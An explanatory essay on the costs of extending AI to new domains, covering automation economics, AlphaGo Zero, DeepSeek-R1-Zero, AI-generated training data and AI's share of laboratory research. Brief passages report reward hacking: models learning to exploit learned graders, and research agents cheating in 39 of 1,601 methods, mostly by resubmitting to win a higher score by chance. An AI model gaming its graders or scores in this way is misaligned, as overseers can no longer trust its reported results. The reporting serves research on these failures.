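Running costs are trivial in this model, so whether automation pays for itself depends almost entirely on how many workers the fixed cost is spread across. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save $14,000 a year, or $70,000 over the system's assumed five-year life. Engineering alone would cost about $3 million over the same period, so more than 40 such bakeries would have to share one system to recover that cost.

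Most firms were in the bakery's position. Only 23% of the wages that American businesses paid for visual tasks went to tasks worth automating. The researchers then changed their assumptions to see how much the result would change.

| Assumption | Share of visual-task wages worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system at 2023 costs | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much as the worker it replaces | 30% |
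| The most favourable change to any one cost assumption | 33% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team does the engineering | 49% |
| One system per task serves the whole country | 88% |

The fourth row shows roughly what happens when F falls tenfold. The small team builds the system for $165,000, less than a tenth of the original figure, but maintenance still costs $122,840 a year. The five-year total falls only from about $3 million to $780,000, and most of the remaining cost is maintenance. A developer who automates building systems but not maintaining them will gain much less than the drop in building cost suggests.

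Falling costs also expand automation slowly because firms and tasks differ so much in size. Some tasks would justify a system costing more than $100 million, while others would not justify one costing $1,000. Each tenfold fall in cost therefore makes only another portion of the work worth automating. In the simulations, if total system costs halved every year from 2022, tasks accounting for half of visual-task wages would be worth automating by 2026. If costs fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

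Sharing systems between firms has a larger effect. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is bigger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work on its own. Sharing within an industry would provide most of the gain from sharing nationally. But Svanberg and colleagues doubted firms would start sharing quickly. Firms may refuse to share their data, a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, and someone has to persuade thousands of separate companies to buy.

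These results cover only systems that are built or adapted for a single task and completely replace a worker on that task. About 40% of the tasks needed more than 95% accuracy, a range for which the researchers had no cost data and had to extrapolate. They also applied the engineering costs of one forecasting project to every visual task, which is a crude assumption, although cutting those costs by 80% did not raise the result above 33%.

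*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, revised the model to let a system do part of a task and leave the rest to a person. It reported new training experiments with 80 combinations of task difficulty, model size and amount of data. It estimated that only 10.8% of the pay for visual tasks was worth automating when each firm had its own system, and most of that was partial automation. The share rose to 96.7% when firms in the same industry group shared a system, and to 99.6% with national sharing. Because the cost model also changed, the drop from 23% to 10.8% does not mean that automation became less attractive after 2024. In both versions, fixed costs rule out automating most of the work for a firm acting alone.

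### The long tail of small domains

Work has a long tail, with a few large categories and a great many small ones. Many thousands of offices process invoices, but far fewer organisations inspect antique violins for repairs or decide which scientists may use a particle accelerator.

Suppose one domain has 10,000 sites, another 1,000 domains have ten sites each, and every site would save $200,000, as in the insurance example. Each group could save $2 billion in total. A purpose-built system for the large domain costs $2 million, a thousandth of what it saves. The small domains need a thousand such systems, which would cost $2 billion, the entire saving. If the small domains had nine sites each, each system would lose money.

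A method that takes a lot of work to adapt to each new field can transform the largest fields and leave most others unchanged, even if it would work in all of them. This pattern follows from the argument from labour, and purpose-built systems fit it well.

In the 2010s, a tool for finding patients at high risk of dialysis cost one American health system $220,000, according to *Machine Learning in Health Care*. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* cites a more recent example, a hospital platform with four AI tools that cost $1.7 million over five years, or $425,000 per tool. The platform paid for itself by bringing in additional procedures. Children's imaging is likely to lose money, according to the same article, because hospitals scan far fewer children and so have fewer cases over which to spread the same costs.

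### How a general model changes the sum

A general model lets many domains share one development cost. If a company spends $5 billion on a model that serves a thousand domains with a thousand sites each, the cost is $5,000 per site. Customers pay this through their fees, as part of r, and the charge per site is no higher in a domain with ten sites than in one with ten thousand.

*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) gives an example of a niche use. Research facilities such as particle accelerators receive more requests for time on their instruments than they can grant, so experts rank the proposals. A typical round has 30 to 70 proposals, and at $54.90 per review, the experts' time costs about $1,650 to $3,840. A language model can compare every pair of proposals for $2 to $11 in total. With two rounds a year, a facility would save less than $8,000 annually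 even if its rounds were at the top of that range, so about 50 facilities would have to share a $2 million system for five years before it broke even. A general model can do the work without such a system. However, the comparison covers only fees and reviewers' time, and a facility would still have to check that the rankings were fair and answer complaints from scientists it turned down.

Those remaining costs call for a second version of the rule. Let f be whatever fixed cost is left in the domain, such as a set of test cases, and let c be the one-off cost of getting the system working at each site. Porting then pays if

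n[(s − r)T − c] > f

In the insurance example, (s − r)T is $200,000. If c is $100,000 and f is $50,000, one office is enough to recover the costs. But if c is $250,000, each additional office adds $50,000 to the loss. With enough sites, each one's share of f becomes negligible, but c falls only if the sites are so alike that the work at one can be copied at the next. Svanberg and colleagues' 88% figure includes only the cost of developing and running shared systems, so it is too high wherever c is large.

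The English health service shows how large c can be even for finished products. In 2023 it provided £21 million for 66 hospital organisations, called Trusts, to install AI tools that examine chest scans, an average of about £318,000 each. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, found that the Trusts had to negotiate contracts, connect the tools to their record systems, obtain approvals and train staff. The first tools were due to be in use in December 2023. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 Trusts were using them. Staff also had to assess each scan before looking at the tool's output. This keeps s low, because the tools could help to put urgent cases first or catch something a reader had missed, but could not replace the first reading.

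Work done at one hospital did not fully carry over to the next. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* follows one tool for detecting spinal fractures at five English hospitals, which did not all require the same documents. After signing the contract, the hospitals took 5 to 13 months to approve the handling of patient data. One withdrew, and the other four took another 7 to 12 months to analyse their first scan.

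Hospitals are an extreme case, because they hold sensitive records and mistakes can kill patients. An office worker who pastes a report into a chatbot has almost no integration work to do. Most businesses probably fall between these, depending on how closely the model has to work with their systems.

Liability adds a cost that grows with use. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a year at a site and makes one more serious mistake per 10,000 cases than people would, at a cost of $1 million each time. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, twice the saving in the insurance example. If the system makes fewer serious mistakes than people do, it reduces the expected loss instead. The site needs good test results to know which is true, and a company that tests too little may reject a system that would have paid for itself or buy one that won't.

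### Checking as a running cost

The running cost of a general model is mostly people's time. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) sets out a way to calculate it for staff who run and protect computer systems. If the model is right with probability E, and using it and checking its answer takes a fraction η of the normal time, the new working time as a share of the old is

Eη + (1 − E)(1 + β)

The second term covers wrong answers, after which a person has to do the whole task by hand, and β is the time already lost on the failed attempt. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, β equals η and the share of time saved is E − η. A model that is right 90% of the time and takes 30% of the normal time to use and check saves 60%. At 60% accuracy it saves 30%, and if using and checking it also takes 60% of the normal time, it saves nothing. The formula assumes that staff notice every mistake, so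 the true benefit is smaller where errors are hard to see.

Model fees tend to be small by comparison. *ACEM* (2026) gives two worked examples of software projects. The fees are about 5.5% of the total cost for a simple task, and about 23% of the cost of human oversight for a complex task with little supervision. Cheaper computing would therefore reduce the total cost only slightly in either example. A more accurate model, or one whose work people can check faster, would reduce it more.

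No study has combined all these costs for general models as Svanberg and colleagues did for vision, and in March 2026 Li and colleagues listed language models as future work. The nearest substitute is *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), which compares the time a model could save on a task with how much people use Anthropic's model Claude for it. Among 7,159 tasks on which a model could save at least a quarter of the time, 79% had little or no Claude use. Privacy rules, proprietary systems and the need for live interaction account for some of the gap, which fits the idea that local costs now hold adoption back. But the 79% doesn't measure the share of tasks on which AI would cost more than it saves, because a language model playing the part of a worker estimated the time savings, and some of the people doing these tasks may use other companies' models or may not have tried one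 yet.

### What firms now spend

*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American firms about their AI spending, including software, subscriptions, hardware, training and technical support. Firms had spent an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. A few heavy spenders pull up the 2026 average. More than half of the firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800.

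Professional and business services also expected to spend more per employee ($3,470) than manufacturers (nearly $900). Pretrained models' training data contains far more about office work than about running a particular production line, which would make the models cheaper to adapt to office work. But higher pay in professional services would produce a similar pattern, because each hour saved there is worth more.

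*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives. The median firm planned to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, and the mean was $8.3 million. Small firms mostly paid for subscriptions, while large ones also bought hardware and paid staff to tailor tools to their needs.

Svanberg and colleagues allowed $165,000 for building their cheapest system. The median budget would cover about a fifth of that, and about a fiftieth of the cost of their standard system. A typical firm therefore cannot afford a purpose-built system, but it can rent a general model that someone else has developed. The firms that can afford extensive tailoring are mostly large ones, which can spread the cost over many employees.

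More than 40% of the firms in Baslandze and colleagues' survey had not invested in AI in 2025. The most common reason they gave was that the technology was too immature (42%), and 36% said that their workforce was not yet trained to use it. Better models may remove the first obstacle without any effort by the firm, but the firm itself has to spend staff time, and possibly money, on training.

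## Training without new human data, and AI that does the porting work

Experts' time makes up much of the cost of extending machine learning to a new domain, so the argument from labour would be much weaker if developers could manage without those experts. Developers can try to do this by letting a system make its own training data through practice, or by having AI do the work that experts and engineers do now.

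### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, the successor to DeepMind's AlphaGo, learned Go without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned:

1. A neural network starts with random weights. Given a position, it outputs a probability p for each move and a number v that estimates who will win.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which follow promising lines of play and use the network to judge where they lead. The moves it explores most often get the highest probabilities in a new list, π.
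3. When the game ends, the program counts the score and records the winner as z, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. The improved network makes the next simulations stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, step 4 reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over all the moves. The scheme works because looking ahead finds better moves than the network proposes at first glance. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the fully trained network scored 3,055 without simulations and 5,185 with them.

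After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network was stronger at first and better throughout at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in strength within 24 hours. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games, which evidently gave it no lasting advantage.

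Silver and colleagues give a very short list of everything about Go that they built in, and describe it as what people would have to replace for a different game. They gave the program the legal moves and the scoring rule, represented the board to its network as a 19 × 19 grid, and used the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original during training.

The team even had to choose the scoring rule with some thought, because the usual human ways of counting are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders, as a beginner's game may. They trained with a version of the rules that gives a winner for any final position.

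People also designed the network. Using a design from image recognition added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. This engineering counts towards F, the one-off cost, because it was not specific to Go.

A program can learn Go without new human data because the rules are enough to simulate the game perfectly. A computer can play millions of games and score each one exactly. No set of rules lets a program work out how a patient will respond to a drug or whether a client will accept a design.

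### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to a language model. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had already pretrained. To make R1-Zero, they went straight to reinforcement learning, skipping the usual step of training the model on worked solutions written by people.

Each training step used 32 questions, and the model attempted each one 16 times. It had to write out its reasoning and then put the answer in a set place. A program compared the answer with a reference answer, or ran the submitted code on test cases, and awarded 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. It gave a separate reward for keeping to the format. The training software then compared each attempt with the other 15:

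A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

This is the simple comparison with the average that laboratories use in RL environments, except that the result is also divided by the standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight. If one attempt in 16 is correct, that attempt gets about +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight are correct, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1.

The run had 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

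The table compares what people supplied to the two systems.

| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The rules of Go, which produce any number of games | Tens of thousands of problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic |
| Grader | A scoring rule | Reference answers and test cases |
| Starting knowledge | None | A model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books |
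| Design | The network, the simulations and the use of symmetry | The network, the learning method and the answer format |

The problems included 26,000 in mathematics, many from exams and competitions, and 17,000 from programming contests. These are by-product data, since people wrote them to test students and programmers. The pretrained model contributed much more. It could already solve some of the problems, and comparing its attempts would have taught it nothing if they had all failed. Some of the web pages used in pretraining also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not add these on purpose, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned from them.

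R1-Zero was poorly suited to public use because its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To make the public model, R1, DeepSeek used human annotators again. They rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style, a language model imitated their examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also added training on writing, general questions and safety. R1-Zero's training with an automatic grader had been enough for mathematics but not for general helpfulness. Between R1-Zero and R1, the AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, while the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

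### Why an exact checker matters

Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to grade reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs. They used one for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. They also left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because it was hard to tell whether a proof was correct.

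Proof-checking languages such as Lean remove that difficulty. The writer states every step in a formal language, and a small program verifies that each one follows from the definitions and earlier results, so a persuasive style does not help an incorrect proof pass. Reliable checking matters more as a system attempts more proofs. A grader that wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand would accept about a hundred over 100,000 failed attempts, and reward the system for each.

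Results from 2026 show how far AI can go with a checker of this kind. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI reports that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and that a Lean version of the proof followed a day later. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math reports that its agents took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

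The last two projects started from proofs that people had already found, so they replaced the labour of translating and checking proofs rather than discovering them. This labour is an example of porting work, since an expert would once have had to turn each step into Lean by hand.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean. If a definition is wrong, Lean will certify a proof of the wrong theorem. But an expert may be able to read in an hour a statement whose proof runs to thousands of pages, so the expert's share of the work is tiny. Mathematics is the most favourable case both because it needs so little expert checking and because it is exact. In law or design, deciding what counts as a good result can be most of the job, and nobody can write that decision down once and apply it mechanically to every case.

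### Computation in place of labour

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by practice, saves human labour but uses a great deal of computing. The philosopher Toby Ord explains why in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that in pretraining, each token of text provides about 3 bits of new information even after the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, the model may have to write thousands of tokens before it receives a pass or fail mark, which carries at most one bit.

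For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. For a long office or programming task of a million tokens, it is at most a millionth of a bit. Even this is optimistic, because the mark is worth a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. In general, the information is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. At a success rate of 2%, which some laboratories accept as the minimum for a useful task, H is only 0.14 bits.

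The same reasoning helps to explain R1-Zero. Its 5.3 million correctness marks carried at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits a token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used in pretraining provided about 44 trillion bits, more than eight million times as much. So little feedback from the marks could not have taught the model mathematics from nothing. More plausibly, it taught the model to rely regularly on methods that it had learned from human text but had used only occasionally. Guo and colleagues similarly write that the pretrained model already had substantial potential for complex reasoning. Because R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on human text, it is strong evidence only that a developer can do without new worked solutions.

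AlphaGo Zero could learn from scratch partly because its simulations gave it a target for every move, in addition to the result of each game. The three-day run trained on 1.4 billion sampled positions. A language model working on a business report gets no such guidance for each sentence unless somebody builds a way to provide it.

Ord warns that his numbers are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. A grader can also give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or fail. Some bits are also more useful than others, since it is nearly always worth knowing whether an attempt solved the task, but not the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

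For long tasks, practice is still an expensive substitute for examples, although better algorithms reduce the computing cost every year. At the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues assumed, 64 attempts at one task, each using a million tokens, cost $960. That is within the range that laboratories pay an expert to create the task.

Ord also suspects that training of this kind makes models less general. Pretraining on the web taught them thousands of subjects that their developers never had in mind, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improves their performance on the tasks they practise. He recalls that DeepMind's Atari system usually had more difficulty learning a second game after training on the first. If he is right, the third premise of the argument from labour would hold in a new form, because each domain would need its own practice.

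DeepSeek's results give this some support. The stage of R1's training that focused on reasoning raised its AIME score from 59% to 74%, but of its two scores for general helpfulness, one rose about six points and the other fell about four. One of the founders who spoke to Barber and Denain likewise said mathematics tasks are easy to create but do not transfer as well to other abilities. The broad gains in the MIT survey of occupations do not refute Ord, since practice tasks bought for many professions could have produced them.

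### Training data and graders written by AI

If every domain needs its own practice, somebody has to make the tasks and graders, and AI can do part of that work too. The contest websites where DeepSeek got programming problems typically published the questions but kept the test cases secret. DeepSeek collected 7,655 such problems from two sites and had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated test cases. It then checked the tests against old contest entries. If an entry known to be correct failed a test, DeepSeek discarded the test as faulty. Of the remaining tests, it kept those that caught entries known to be wrong.

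The method replaced nearly all the labour of writing tests, but it depended on a stock of right and wrong answers from human programmers. Programming contests keep such records, but few professions do. A law firm, for example, is more likely to archive its final contracts than its bad drafts.

DeepSeek also used AI to train a grader for general questions. It showed DeepSeek-V3 pairs of answers to the same question and asked which was better. It asked four times for each pair, randomising the order of the answers to offset any bias towards the first, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. This produced 66,000 comparisons of the kind that contractors made for InstructGPT. The training stage that used this grader raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points and the score on ArenaHard, a similar test, by 17.

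Those gains probably overstate how much the model improved. Both tests use language models as judges, and DeepSeek had based its instructions for comparing answers on ArenaHard's. The model may have partly learned to write answers that AI judges score highly, which are not quite the same as answers people find helpful. Guo and colleagues also found that longer training with this kind of reward could lead the model to exploit the grader.

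*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a more demanding experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. An automated audit, in which another model tried to provoke the bad behaviour, scored the results.

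In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and scored 65% on the audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. For comparison, training for one open model used roughly 300,000 pairs of ranked answers at this stage, and Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2.

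The amounts of data are not directly comparable, because the larger datasets were meant to make those models generally helpful and safe, while Sonnet 5 worked only on the ten behaviours that the audit measured. The early version of Opus 4.8 had also already received some relevant training. Even so, AI wrote the data and came within seven points of a leading laboratory's own result.

### How much of the laboratories' work AI does

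Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Code per engineer had risen to more than 45 times its 2024 level.

Neither number says how much faster research goes. In the discussion under a 2026 post on Anthropic by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, one reader considers a laboratory where coding takes half of people's time and every result needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding becomes k times as fast, the laboratory as a whole speeds up by a factor of

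1 / (0.5 + 0.5/k)

With k = 45 this is 1.96, and it would only reach 2 even if coding took no time. If the proportions stayed fixed, the amount of code could at most double too. A 45-fold increase therefore suggests that much of the new code does things nobody would have bothered to program before. In another comment on the post, someone describes this from experience, saying that a team can test more product ideas but good ones turn up about as often as before.

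Anthropic has also tried to measure research directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude led this work under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

An outside assessment is more informative. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Other researchers cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help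 competitors.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

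The two companies may differ in how much they rely on AI, but they also measured different things. Needing a person for 88% of changes could mean a one-line correction each time or hours of rewriting, and the two would affect the pace of research very differently. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

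Most of this work improves general methods, so it belongs to F. Porting a system to insurance or nursing requires similar coding and experiments, and there too AI can save only the share of the work it can do. The rest depends on whether an experiment's success can be checked automatically.

### Research with a score

In the main part of their study, Chen and colleagues gave AI researchers that advantage. They took ten known failures of small open models, such as inventing facts or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, they chose three to five tests and had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours.

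Each agent reads a survey of earlier research, proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before it sees any result. A second model checks that the code matches the paper and does not use the test questions. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and separate software scores it. All five agents can read each other's results before they try again.

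For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The software combines the test scores with a geometric mean, so the agents could not score well by fixing only what was easy. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 people for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. Each person had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had published on one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

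Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct contest, because the people had to submit one idea without seeing how it performed. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so it was partly luck. Even allowing for this, AI compares well on cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the processors. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200 and produced one untested idea. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

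Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a winning method.

AI took over almost all of the adaptation here. People decided which failures mattered, assembled and validated the tests, and kept some of them hidden. This testing work had to be thorough, because when the agents had only one test to improve on, the improvements they found did not carry over to other tests.

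### Research without one

Developers often have to choose a direction before they can test anything, and the evidence on AI's ability to do that is much less favourable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

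People found this hard, and before the discussion their preferences agreed 53% of the time. After it, they agreed 68% of the time when they felt strongly. The final test keeps only pairs with strong opinions and a gap of at least two points. There are 92 of these, and the estimated human agreement on them is 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two scored near chance and one below it. Given the margin of error, this is better evidence that models had not improved than that they had become worse. Baig and colleagues found one hopeful sign in Fable 5, which reached 69% on 74 pairs in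 which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each one stuck to it.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who can be wrong, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. In Chen and colleagues' study, ideas from people with similar experience did not help the agents at all. But nobody has shown that the proposals models prefer turn out better, so this is no reason to trust the models' choices instead.

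In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of experiment design, the best model beat the baseline set by human experts. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) finds the weakness in the choice of specific approach. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models often proposed the same problems and general methods as the researchers, but seldom the same specific approaches. A proposal can differ from what researchers did and still be good, but experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the most unusual ones worst. They marked the AI proposals down most on their chance of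 success.

These studies disagree about whether models are worse at choosing questions or at planning how to answer them, perhaps because they cover different fields and use different standards. They agree that a model's plan can look good and still be unlikely to work. An organisation entering a new domain therefore needs a way to find out quickly which plans work.

Chen and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Their agents could test about 150 methods because each took only half an hour to train, a total of 75 hours of processor time. If each trial took a week, as it might for a system that has to manage a project from start to finish, the same search would take nearly three years, or about seven months with five trials running at once. Developers can shorten the search with a quick test that predicts the slow result, but someone who knows the field well enough must first decide what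 that test should measure.

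## What the cost of extension implies for the pace of progress

Extending AI to each new domain takes work, but this implies that AI will spread gradually, one domain after another, only if money or experts will run out, or if some of the work takes a long time however much anyone spends. Otherwise, a laboratory with enough money and experts could prepare a thousand domains in the same year.

People who predict gradual progress also mean different things by it. The economist Robin Hanson argues that no single AI project will suddenly get far ahead of the rest. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow effects on society even if the technology improves quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the models lack an ability they would need to do most jobs. Any one of these views could be right while the others are wrong.

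### Capability as accumulated content

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself might go from obscurity to dominance very quickly. Hanson replied that this would require a powerful, undiscovered insight into the architecture of thinking, and that such insights are rare. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements. Hanson expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compares intelligence to a collection of tools, where most of the value lies in the more specific ones.

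Part of this view came from Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form programs could use. Hanson defended Cyc in a 2008 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, quoting Lenat and a colleague, who called content the "bottleneck or chokepoint to achieving AI". Lenat planned to enter knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. In the comments, Hanson wrote that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use "random human writings".

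The opposite happened, since language models learned from ordinary web pages. Hanson was right that content matters but wrong about where it would come from. The mistake matters for the argument from labour because the web pages already existed, while Cyc's entries had to be written one by one. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, gives Hanson the point on human content because the leading systems rely so heavily on imitating experts, but gives Yudkowsky a point because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, whereas Hanson's view implies more reuse.

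Lenat also held that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. If so, each domain makes the next one easier to add, and progress that depends on content could start slowly and then speed up. The experiments in which pretraining on ordinary text replaced large amounts of Python code fit this idea.

According to a summary in the book, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave more than 10%. But Hanson thought machine intelligence spread among many owners could still grow fast by the standards of today's economy. His argument is mainly about whether one competitor can leave the others behind.

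The engineer Eric Drexler made a related argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes at length. Drexler describes general intelligence as a large set of services, each with a limited task such as translating or planning. He separates the service of doing a task from that of learning how to do it.

This design need not be slow either. Drexler's list of services includes developing, testing and upgrading AI systems, so the services could do much of the porting work. One reader, Peter McCluskey, remarked that the proposal "removes the 'self-' from recursive self-improvement". He expected people to divide a large goal, such as curing cancer, into smaller ones and spend time checking them, but he estimated that this would cause a delay of between hours and months.

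The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that end-to-end systems, wherever feasible, work better than structured ones. Shah expected services to come first, because structured approaches need less computing, but expected a single general system to overtake them later at most tasks. Another critic noted that combining services is more efficient if many of them need similar faculties. Hanson answered that even the best learned systems have a lot of internal structure and that broader ones will need more.

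Today's products support both sides. Scaffolds and checkers divide up the work as Drexler expected, but one pretrained model typically supplies the language, general knowledge and reasoning for thousands of products.

### Slow adoption or a missing ability

Narayanan and Kapoor, who published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025, see a long chain of causes between a more capable model and a changed society. Narayanan's slides divide this chain into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as language models. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals then start using the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt.

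Each stage takes time, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect impacts to be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Their argument would hold even if developers could produce every label and practice task for free, because integration and institutional change would still take time. For the same reason, a new model with impressive abilities is not evidence against it.

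Their idea of slowness is also relative. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the essay, notes that before ChatGPT, most people would have called it fast if AI transformed the world within decades.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel rejects slow adoption as an explanation, calling it "cope" for missing capabilities. Borrowing a comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants fit into the economy at once, so a model with the same abilities should too. He adds that the model would be easier to take on than a person, since it could read a company's files in minutes and the company could copy a model that had already proved itself.

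Patel thinks models lack the ability to learn on the job, and he takes the laboratories' spending as evidence. The laboratories pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn as people do, because people do not rehearse every program they might need. Otherwise, he says, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to automate 95% of office jobs completely, is not close.

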